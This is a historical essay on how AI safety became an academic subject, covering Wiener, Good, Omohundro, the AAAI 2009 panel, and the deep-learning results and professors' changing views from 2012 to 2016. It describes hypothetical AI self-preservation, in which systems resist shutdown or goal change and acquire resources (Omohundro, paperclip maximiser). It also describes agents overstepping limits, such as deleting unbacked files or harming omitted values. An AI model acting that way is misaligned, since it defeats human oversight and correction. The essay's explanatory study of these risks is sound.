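# How AI Safety Became an Academic Research Subject

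## AI safety before 2012 and the profession's early scepticism

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems that behave in unintended ways or that people misuse. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) defines an aligned system slightly more broadly, as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Universities now have centres, professors and doctoral students in the subject, but they had almost none until about 2012. The few people who worked on it before then were mostly outside computer science departments, and the leading AI researchers who examined the subject in 2008 and 2009 remained largely unworried about its central concern,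 the loss of human control.

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener described a simple case of misalignment in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science* in 1960. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise productivity. The factory works as programmed, but it keeps making bottles that nobody buys, and by the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsaleable stock may have bankrupted him. The owner wanted profit but specified output, which increases profit only as long as the bottles sell.

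An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A bottle-maker's bankruptcy is not an existential risk. The machine in his factory would endanger everyone only under further assumptions, chiefly that it is far more capable than people and that nobody can stop it in time. The usual reason for expecting such machines was the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which AI able to design better AI would improve very fast and far surpass humans. Much of the disagreement before 2012 was about these assumptions, and much less was about the fact that a program given the wrong objective can do harm.

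### Warnings within computing, 1960 to 2010

Wiener rejected the comfortable belief that a machine can only give back what people have put into it and therefore stays open to human correction at any time. His counter-example was a checkers program that scored possible moves by weighted factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it reviewed its past games and changed the weights to those that corresponded best with winning. After ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the factors but might not have foreseen the tactics at all.

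Wiener also argued that an off switch helps only someone who knows it is time to use it, and a machine that acts faster than people can follow may finish before they know. His worst case was a learning machine in charge of a nuclear arsenal. Nobody can train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from the country's actual goals, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival. He advised people to make certain, before starting such a machine, that its purpose is the one they really want and not just something similar.

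Five years later, the statistician I. J. Good made the argument for an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called it the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. His opening claim was that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). His argument leaves out how much harder each improvement is than the one before. If the difficulty rises fast enough, machines get better without any explosion.

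Good's idea reached the public mainly through other people. As Burden recounts, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge built on it in a 1993 essay about a coming "singularity", a point after which technological change becomes incomprehensibly rapid. Vinge warned of human extinction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was optimistic about the singularity and predicted it for 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at the edge of the "visionary fringe", or beyond it, and compared belief in the singularity with belief in the Rapture. Burden considers that scepticism perfectly reasonable, since these writers had neither a formal framework nor observations to support such large claims.

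Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington had already taken a more technical approach in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), a paper presented at the AI profession's own annual conference. They asked how a planning program could obey Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must not injure a human being. The National Science Foundation and the US Navy were among their funders. They deliberately chose mundane examples. In one, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that it has not backed up. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

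Their remedy was to give the planner constraints as well as goals. Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ its state after the plan's j-th action. A plan satisfies the constraint *dont-disturb(C)* if every instance of the condition C that holds in W₀ also holds in every later Wⱼ. The agent must not add violations, but it need not repair those that existed at the start. Any set of these constraints is therefore consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. A weaker constraint, *restore(C)*, requires only that the condition hold again when the plan is complete, and the planner may violate it if the user's goal requires. The planner thus puts safety first, then the user's command, then tidiness.

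Before adding an action, the planner checks each of its effects against each constraint. Suppose every file must either exist or be on tape, and the planner considers deleting a file that is not on tape. It could show that the harmful effect already held at the start, but here the file exists. It could prevent the circumstances under which the action has that effect, but deletion always removes the file. That leaves archiving the file first. If the planner can't do that, it must refuse the action and look for another way to free the space. The check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraint.

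Weld and Etzioni called their paper a "call to arms" and closed it with open questions. Their method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about its world, that nothing else changes that world and that every action has a predictable result. It also requires somebody to list what the agent must not disturb, and an incomplete list fails in much the same way as the incomplete statement of a purpose that Wiener described. Still, the paper is evidence that a mainstream conference would accept work on preventing unintended harm when it was presented as a definition, an algorithm and an analysis of running time.

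The standard AI textbook also raised the concern. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, and Peter Norvig published the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, and its last section was titled "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that the section pointed to good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. The third edition, published in 2010, went much further. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the few organisations then working on the problem, quotes it at length. The edition discussed six risks. Five of them, including unemployment and loss of accountability, got a paragraph or two each, while the risk that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race got three and a half pages.

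Russell and Norvig named three sources of danger. A system may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening and launches a counterattack. Its designers may give it the wrong utility function, the numerical score that it tries to maximise. A system told to minimise human suffering over time, for example, might conclude that it should end the human race quickly, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise. Or the system may learn to behave in ways that nobody intended, which they considered the most serious case and the only one peculiar to AI. According to MIRI, 1,200 universities used the book. Students who read as far as section 26.3 therefore met the argument in a respected textbook, but very few of their teachers took it up. Russell recalls that in 2010 the people who worried about superhuman AI were "mostly outsiders rather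 than mainstream AI researchers", and says he became convinced in 2013 that the issue belonged in the mainstream.

One work the textbook cited was *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), by Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher outside the universities. He argued that a system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully unless its designers take great care. In the accompanying talk, which he later put online as Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he used the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no wish to live, because it cannot play while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire resources, since more computing power would improve its play, and to resist a change of goal, since that would mean less chess. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal, with odd exceptions such as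 the goal of turning oneself off.

The argument depends on a particular kind of machine. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by a charity evaluator, says the system must act as an agent, use a model of the world to estimate the results of its actions, and choose among those actions by scoring the results, all over a very broad range of subjects. An ordinary chess program of 2008 did this only within chess, and because its model of the world did not include an off switch, it could not make plans about one.

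Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls listeners at his early lectures who stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. Others told him that he was anthropomorphising, or that his point held only for evolved, emotional or logic-based systems. This is only his side of the dispute, but if it is accurate, most of the objections did not address his argument about AI drives, which does not refer to emotion or evolution. The objection about logic-based systems comes closest to a real difficulty, because the machines people build might not reason in the way he assumed.

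### The full-time researchers and their budgets

By about 2010, two small organisations employed most of the people who worked on the long-term control of AI as a job. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and researcher, founded the first, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000. According to Burden, its original mission was to build safe advanced AI. It later switched from building such systems to studying their dangers, though the change is hard to date, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the second, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in 2005. A few people worked on the problem elsewhere, including Omohundro and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

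Their work was largely conceptual. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky described the design features and goal architecture that would make an AI benevolent, and examined how its psychology might differ from a human's. He next proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that those wishes agree. The proposal did not settle how much agreement would be enough, and Burden describes it as more a design philosophy than a blueprint.

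Bostrom's best-known contribution from these years is a thought experiment about a superintelligent system given the task of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists interference, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. The obvious fix, asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a shutdown, also fails because the system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. It keeps counting, and has a reason to turn the planet into machinery for counting paperclips. The example shows why a small correction to an objective may not help, but it assumes a machine that maximises without limit, and researchers in the 2000s had no such machine to examine.

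The two institutes had modest funding for this work around 2010, probably less than $2 million a year between them. GiveWell put each institute's annual budget at about $1 million in August 2015. Their earlier budgets were probably smaller, since that estimate followed a year of unusual publicity for the subject. The Oxford institute also studied other threats to humanity's future, so only part of its budget went to AI.

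A professor of computer science had little reason to join them. Academic careers depend on grants, doctoral students, recognised research problems and publications that colleagues respect. AI safety in this sense had no journal and no regular grant programme. Omohundro's paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, a marginal meeting, and Yudkowsky's institute published much of his work itself. Doctoral students need questions they can answer in a few years and an accepted way to test the answers, and it is difficult to see what would have counted as a successful thesis on coherent extrapolated volition. Weld and Etzioni had shown that part of the subject could take an ordinary academic form, but their approach suited planning programs with perfect knowledge, which were quite different from the superhuman machines that worried other writers.

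Ignorance of the arguments may also have contributed. GiveWell began its inquiry by asking why mainstream computer scientists had engaged with them so little. It concluded that they had paid the subject limited attention before 2015, and it found the existing discussions unconvincing. GiveWell already thought the risk plausible and worth preparing for, so its judgement of the sceptics was hardly neutral. By then, the profession had examined the question once, fairly formally.

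### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the field's main scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a study of AI's long-term influence on society, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's page on the study lists 25 members, including the two chairs. David McAllester, Milind Tambe and David Waltz chaired its subgroups, and the other members included Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun.

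The panel's members were eminent, and one of them, Etzioni, had written the 1994 call to arms. None came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, and Russell, Norvig and Omohundro were not members either, so the people then making the argument about AI risk were absent. The panel's terms of reference did name Good and Vinge, and its task included responding to concerns about the loss of human control and sorting the "myths and potential realities" of public anxiety.

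After some months of email and telephone calls, nineteen panel members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. The chairs presented highlights at a session of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence on 15 July, where six other panelists were also listed as speakers (IJCAI 2009), and issued an interim report in August. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman 2009) arranges the findings by the panel's three subgroups.

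McAllester chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control, which dealt with the fears Good and Vinge had raised. The panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling people and organisations outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists were generally comfortable, and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". It added that the public needed to learn how AI could improve human life.

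The same subgroup also wanted more research. Its members broadly agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computational systems would be valuable for minimising unexpected outcomes. Only "some panelists" also recommended technical work on the intelligence explosion itself, to define it better, classify the forms it might take, and so get a clearer idea of how likely each form was and what risks it carried. They said that nobody had yet stated the hypothesis well enough to judge it, not that the danger was real. This view is slightly at odds with the advice to assure the public that an intelligence explosion was improbable.

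Tambe's subgroup, on shorter-term challenges, recommended work on privacy, on collaboration between people and machines, on smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control, and on systems that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also discussed deliberate misuse. The chairs knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used AI methods maliciously, but they could easily imagine malware that learned about its targets over long periods. The panel favoured research on defences before any such evidence appeared. Waltz's subgroup, on ethical and legal questions, considered autonomous systems' decisions about medical therapy or the targeting of weapons, and who is liable when such systems make serious mistakes. It also discussed the consequences of machines displaying emotions that they do not have.

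The panel therefore supported a fair amount of AI safety, if the term includes misuse and ordinary unintended behaviour. Its scepticism concerned large-scale loss of control. It is difficult to say how much weight that scepticism deserves. The members knew the technology as well as anyone, but the interim report gives almost no argument for its conclusions, states no probabilities and doesn't record how many members held each view. A final version seems never to have appeared. When a collection of essays on the singularity included the document three years later, its title was still *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

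Public concern was one reason for holding the study. Some panelists believed that non-experts felt a sense of urgency, and the chairs mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and its forthcoming film adaptation. Ten days after the conference session, The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) added to that sense of urgency and gave readers an impression of alarm that is very hard to find in the following month's interim report. Horvitz told the newspaper that technologists were "replacing religion", and he likened some of their ideas to the Rapture, as Rees had done before him.

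The state of AI in 2009 probably did as much as anything to keep the panel calm. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 had faced a sudden new ability to modify genetic material, and a moratorium on the research was fresh in their minds. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", the chairs wrote, and its own scientists called the pace "somewhat disappointing" given earlier hopes. The chairs did notice that companies were using more AI and that its methods were spreading to developers outside research. Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* some five years later that the panel had thought developments called for careful study but not urgent action, and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

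## Machine-learning results from 2012 to 2016 and the professors who changed their minds

The members of the AAAI panel that met in 2009 were used to slow progress. Between 2012 and 2016, neural networks did several things that specialists had not expected so soon. In the same years, some senior professors began to argue that AI needed research on keeping machines under control, and several of them gave recent progress as a reason. The timing supports that explanation fairly well for the general mood of the field, but less well for some of the best-known individuals, including Stuart Russell, who had raised the question before any of these results existed.

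### Image recognition, Atari games and Go

In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses per photograph and made an error if all five were wrong. The Toronto program had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The previous year's winner also had an error rate of about 26%, so the older methods had more or less stopped improving when the Toronto program cut errors by two fifths.

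The program, later known as AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds to a simple pattern such as an edge or a patch of colour. The next layer applies its own filters to the output of the first, so it can respond to combinations of edges. This continues up to the last layer, which gives every category a score. Nobody designs the filters, which start as random numbers. For each batch of labelled photographs, the training procedure calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error, then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces it. AlexNet had eight layers and about 60 million adjustable numbers. It trained for five or six days on 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. Its rivals mostly relied on features that vision researchers had worked out by hand over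 many years, so people were as surprised by the method that won as by the size of the win.

A year later DeepMind, a London start-up, applied the same kind of network to choosing actions. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a program to play seven video games from the 1970s and 1980s using only the screen image and the score. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards, which here were changes in the score. The researchers gave the program the list of available joystick actions but no description of the objects in the games, such as balls or aliens.

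The program, a "deep Q-network" or DQN, takes in the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each possible action a, it outputs a number, Q(s, a), that estimates the total future reward from taking that action in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Correct estimates would satisfy, on average, the equation Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The estimates are wrong at first, and training repeatedly moves the left side of the equation towards the right. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random to keep trying new things. It also stores its last million experiences and learns from random samples of them, because consecutive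 frames are so alike that learning from them in order is inefficient and can make the estimates diverge.

DeepMind's program used the same design and settings for every game, and it beat all earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. Specialists had reasons to doubt that this could work. A neural network called TD-Gammon had learned to play backgammon at a superhuman level about twenty years earlier, but attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went badly. Mnih and colleagues write that these failures led to a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. Other researchers then showed that Q-learning combined with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates might never settle down, and most of the field switched to simpler linear methods with better guarantees.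 DeepMind's program worked even though DeepMind had no new guarantee that its estimates would settle down.

A larger version, covering 49 games, appeared in the journal *Nature* in February 2015. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," Russell said in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He also said that the program failed at games in which a person would think "I need to unlock the door" and then fetch the key, because it could not treat unlocking a door as a single step and had to plan in individual joystick movements. Such games remained unsolved for some time, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

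DeepMind's next famous program played Go, which researchers had long considered the hardest of the classic board games for a computer. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so no program can search all the possibilities. Chess programs avoid searching everything by looking some moves ahead and estimating who is winning, but nobody knew how to program a good estimate for Go.

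Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, had their program AlphaGo learn the estimate. They first trained a 13-layer "policy network" on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the expert's next move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself and was adjusted towards the moves that led to wins. A separate "value network" learned to predict the winner from a single position. It trained on 30 million positions, each from a different self-played game, because a network trained on every position of the same game tends to memorise the result. During a match, the program explores a tree of possible continuations. At each point it follows the move with the highest sum of two terms, the average result so far and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's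 probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore favours moves with a high P at first, but relies more on their average results as it tries them more often. When it reaches a new position, it averages the value network's prediction with the result of one fast game played out to the end. AlphaGo then plays the move that the search tried most often.

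AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. No program had beaten a professional on the full board before, and Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought this "at least a decade away". The improvement was also abrupt. Without any search, AlphaGo's policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program, compared with 11% for the best earlier neural network. In March 2016, two months after the paper appeared, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

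### Bart Selman on the change of sentiment

Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, spoke in January 2015 at a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. He reported that sentiment had shifted "among a good fraction of AI researchers" and that progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically. He attributed this to a series of events, mainly that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years.

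Selman thought perception mattered so much because other areas of AI depended on it. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search, planning and decision-making on the assumption that something would "somehow" give the machine a description of its surroundings, but nothing did. For example, he said that Stanley, the self-driving car of 2005, drove around "blind". Once a program could tell what was in front of a camera, it could put these older methods to use. He pointed to RoboBrain, a project to build a shared store of knowledge for household robots. These robots were learning to recognise what people were doing from video, to anticipate what they would do next, and to plan sequences of hundreds of actions with existing techniques. If he was right, progress in perception was a better reason to revise a forecast than a record score at labelling photographs would be alone, because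 many branches of AI stood to improve together.

Selman said that the core ideas of deep learning dated from the mid-1980s but had lacked several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He took their success as evidence for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", that machine intelligence depends mainly on the growth of computing power. He also admitted in passing that the field had not predicted the advance and that many AI researchers had moved away from neural networks. This is awkward for the 2009 panel, whose reassurances rested largely on its members' knowledge of their own field, because within a few years much of that field had misjudged which of its methods would work. One unforeseen success does not show that others will follow. But if the hardware hypothesis is even roughly right, bigger computers could bring further progress without anyone having a new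 idea, which makes it less comforting that nobody can see the path to human-level AI.

He also named causes outside the universities. Many people were supplying data online from which machines could learn how humans think about the world. Companies had built engineering teams, such as the one behind IBM's question-answering system Watson. Google, Facebook and Baidu had strong commercial interests in AI, on a scale "never seen before in our field".

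Selman expected combining perception, learning, inference and planning to be a "game changer", but he listed common sense and the deeper meaning of language as important unknowns. He borrowed an example from Oren Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." To work out that "it" refers to the table, a reader has to know that Styrofoam breaks easily.

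He said that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but that there was "no consensus on what should be done about this". He also said that the biologists' meeting of 1975, the model for the 2009 panel, was of limited use as an example. Experiments with recombinant DNA put researchers and the public at immediate risk, and physical containment and a ban on certain experiments did a lot to reduce that risk. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but the underlying technologies would be much harder to restrict, because face recognition already existed and autonomous systems were needed for driving and financial trading.

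He preferred safeguards that keep a system's behaviour within acceptable boundaries. These might be constraints that the system can be proved to obey, much as Weld and Etzioni had proposed in 1994, or separate AI modules that monitor the main system while it runs. He noted that such proofs are difficult in new or unpredictable environments. He also told his audience that the subject offered "many interesting research opportunities". A professor could therefore work on verification or monitoring out of interest in the problem, without holding any view about human extinction.

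Selman cited no survey and named no one to support the "good fraction", and he was speaking at a meeting called to discuss the subject. His talk is good evidence of what one well-informed sceptic had come to believe about his colleagues, but not of how large the fraction was.

### Stuart Russell and the fixed objective

In the first edition of his textbook with Norvig, written when neural networks could do very little, Russell had asked what would happen if AI succeeded. The passage, which he later used in talks, begins with a scene from David Lodge's novel *Small World* in which the hero asks a panel of literary theorists, "What if you were right?" None of them seems to have considered the question. Russell and Norvig remarked that asking AI researchers "What if you succeed?" could cause similar confusion. They mentioned some futurists' suggestion that humanity's survival might matter less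 once it had created higher intelligences, but went no further than "Something to think about, anyway." Russell told Quanta Magazine that people in AI had not been thinking much about success, probably because it was too far away.

Russell held the Chaire Blaise Pascal in Paris from 2012 to 2014, according to O'Reilly's short biography, *Stuart Russell*. In the summer of 2013 he took his concern to the mainstream of AI, asking "What if we succeed?" in *The Future of AI*, a presentation for a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Horvitz and Selman had presented the AAAI panel's reassuring findings at the same conference series four years earlier. Russell listed reasons to believe that the field could succeed in creating intelligent systems: progress was accelerating, an industrial and military race was under way, and "we may soon have a roadmap". By late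 February 2014 he was also on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014).

The best-known story about Russell's thinking comes from the same stay in Paris. One winter evening in 2014, he was on the Metro to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. As he tells it in Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty*, it "just sprang into my mind" that the purpose of AI was in some sense the overall quality of human experience. A machine serving that purpose could never be certain what people wanted, and would have to keep learning it from them. Russell had already been on the conference panel the summer before, so he knew the problem by then, and his idea on the train was part of an answer rather than a conversion.

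Russell thought the problem lay in how AI researchers defined their work. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". AI, he argued, had followed operations research, statistics and economics in taking the objective from outside. The engineer supplies a utility function and the machine maximises it. If the outcome is bad, people say that the decisions were excellent but the utility function was wrong, and that this isn't the AI system's fault. Russell asked why not, since we would certainly blame a person who behaved that way.

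The Atari player is an example of what he meant. It tries to increase the score it is given. This is harmless in a video game, because only the score matters there and the program can only move a joystick. A household robot has a wider choice of actions and an objective that leaves things out. Russell's example was a robot that has to feed hungry children, finds nothing in the fridge and puts the cat in the oven, because nobody told it that the cat was worth anything. In his talk *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* he said that if the objective omits some of the things that people value, the best policy for the machine "often sets those elements to extreme values". The machine has reason to use up something the objective omits, even entirely, for a small gain in something the objective includes. More intelligence makes the problem worse, because a better optimiser finds more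 of these trades. Russell therefore had to assume only that machines would be competent, not that they would become malevolent. He combined this with Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources.

Russell proposed that machines learn the objective from people through inverse reinforcement learning, a technique he had worked on since the late 1990s. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse version looks for the reward that would explain observed behaviour. A robot that watches its owner get out of bed and go to the trouble of making coffee with a noisy grinder and hot water should infer that the owner values coffee in the morning. The robot does not come to want coffee for itself. Russell added that the machine should begin with a very broad range of guesses about what people value and should be averse to risk. Unlike a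 machine that is certain of its objective, it would then have a reason to ask before doing anything drastic, because an action that is excellent under one guess may be terrible under another.

He did not think this would be easy, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and their values differ between cultures. He also admitted that nobody knew how much a small error in the learned values would matter as machines became more capable, arguably the most important question about the approach. In the approach's favour, he pointed to the enormous record of human behaviour in books and films, including how people judge that behaviour, and to a commercial incentive, since few people would buy a domestic robot after the first report of one cooking a cat.

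Much of Russell's effort went into answering colleagues who thought the worry premature. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment published on 14 November 2014, he argued that AI's central problem was one of values. The title alludes to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is feasible, though the cases in which experts correctly called something impossible are seldom retold. Russell did not claim that superintelligence was near. According to the summary in CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), he held that concern requires no proof of catastrophe, only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". A sceptic could fairly reply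 that a great many dangers would meet such a low standard. He also rejected calls to regulate basic research. He wanted control to become an ordinary part of AI, as containment is of nuclear fusion research.

According to the CSER summary, Russell also observed that senior AI researchers were considerably more optimistic about the field's prospects than they had been a few years earlier. He concluded that everyone should be correspondingly more concerned, though the optimistic researchers did not necessarily agree. He also said that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Many readers saw the remark in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the widely read blog Slate Star Codex. If he was right, some professors who seemed to change their minds around 2015 had only become more willing to say what they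 already thought. His claim is hard to check because he named nobody, and he had an obvious interest in mainstream researchers adopting his view.

### Extinction and reliability

The professors who spoke up around 2015 had different worries. Russell thought that misaligned machines could threaten the human species. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of AAAI, welcomed new money for safety research but considered basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks to be the realistic risks, as Stauth reported in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (2015). In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), Dietterich objected that people usually discussed AI as if researchers were piling up "Smartonium", a substance that would start a chain reaction once enough of it was in one place. The essay's full title continues "and How to Prevent One",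 so he evidently thought some kind of explosion was conceivable, but he did not consider it one of the main risks of AI.

That January, Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the 2009 study, wrote a post for computer scientists titled *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The post opened with the past year's public debate and the "luminaries" who had spoken of a threat to humanity. It did not present a new machine-learning result as the reason for writing. AlexNet did not introduce either man to the subject, since both had already examined such questions on the AAAI panel, when progress was still slow.

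The titles of research projects from 2015 are another clue to what professors wanted to work on. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, included several in a presentation on AI risk. Dietterich's project was on making AI robust and transparent by detecting anomalies, and Percy Liang of Stanford's was on predicting failures. Francesca Rossi, a specialist in how groups combine their preferences, proposed to study safety constraints and ethical principles in collective decision-making. Each of these projects would be worth doing even if superintelligence were impossible. Russell's "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning" was closer to the long-term concern, though he too argued that domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share human values long before any machine became smarter than its makers. The titles don't establish motives, since a professor who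 feared extinction might still have chosen a modest project because it could be finished.

Slate Star Codex is a convenient but one-sided source on the researchers who were more worried. Its author compiled a list of eminent researchers to answer journalists who had written that no real AI expert was concerned, and he included only people with strong views about superintelligence. Even so, their views differed. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, was about to publish a book that presented the singularity as both an existential threat and an existential opportunity. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, saw a significant chance of human-level AI within his audience's lifetimes and said that such machines "will not be under our control". He wanted social, legal and political arrangements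 that would make this turn out well, and he warned that making superintelligent slaves would create superintelligent adversaries. Sutton agreed with Russell that the prospect was serious, but came close to the opposite conclusion about whether people should try to keep control.

The most surprising name is David McAllester, who had chaired the AAAI subgroup on the loss of control. The panel's overall verdict was sceptical, yet McAllester is quoted as calling the singularity an "incredibly dangerous scenario" and as believing that machines able to design better machines are inevitable. His opinions suggest that the panel was less united than its interim report implied. His argument hardly depended on recent results. He wrote that nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive, and recalled that the AI pioneer John McCarthy used to say between five and five hundred years. Given that uncertainty,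 it seemed prudent to him to think about friendly AI. He also expected the first general systems to be too limited to be dangerous, so researchers could experiment on them safely.

### The order of events

Some of the most spectacular machine-learning results came too late to explain why the professors began to act. Thousands of researchers began signing an open letter on keeping AI beneficial in January 2015, well before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo may have helped to keep the subject alive or to recruit younger people, but it can't explain the letter. The *Nature* paper on Atari games was also too late, coming out a month after Selman's talk. By the time of the talk, he and his colleagues could have known about AlexNet, similar advances in speech recognition, DeepMind's first Atari paper, and Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million.

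The timing leaves even less room for the three famous results to have influenced Russell. He put his question to the profession in the summer of 2013, some months before the first Atari paper and well before the main wave of newspaper warnings in 2014. Only AlexNet came early enough to influence him, and it may have, since he was already saying that progress was accelerating. But when he later listed the advances that impressed him, deep learning was only one item, alongside new probabilistic programming languages, which were close to his own research, and progress in planning long sequences of behaviour. The results probably affected his sense of urgency more than his view of the problem, which he had described in print years before.

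Others had been convinced even earlier. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote that he had taken the singularity seriously since 2006, partly because of Kurzweil's book and partly because of what he saw happening in computer vision, where Bayesian statistics and cheap processors impressed him. Shane Legg ended his doctoral dissertation with a warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. He later co-founded DeepMind, which built both the Atari player and AlphaGo.

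Dates tell us little about why some researchers first spoke about AI safety in 2015, because by then the technical results, the corporate money and the press coverage had all arrived within about two years. A researcher who signed a letter that January might have been responding to any of these, or to the example of Russell, whose textbook many researchers taught from. In *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, Krakovna (2015) quotes the abstract of a lecture in which Russell began from the "dire warnings" in the news rather than a technical result, although he was addressing the general public.

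The professors' own explanations are limited evidence of why they changed their minds. Russell told the Metro story in detail about eight years later, and people tend to remember a gradual change as a single moment. A scientist would also rather credit an experiment than a newspaper for changing his mind, and might do so sincerely. People whose views AlexNet didn't change were seldom asked why. Statements made at the time are more reliable, and they agree with the later ones on the main points. Russell's slides from 2013 confirm that he was speaking then, and Selman described the shift while it was still happening. These statements are evidence of what the men believed and when, but they don't establish whether Russell would have gone public if AlexNet had lost.

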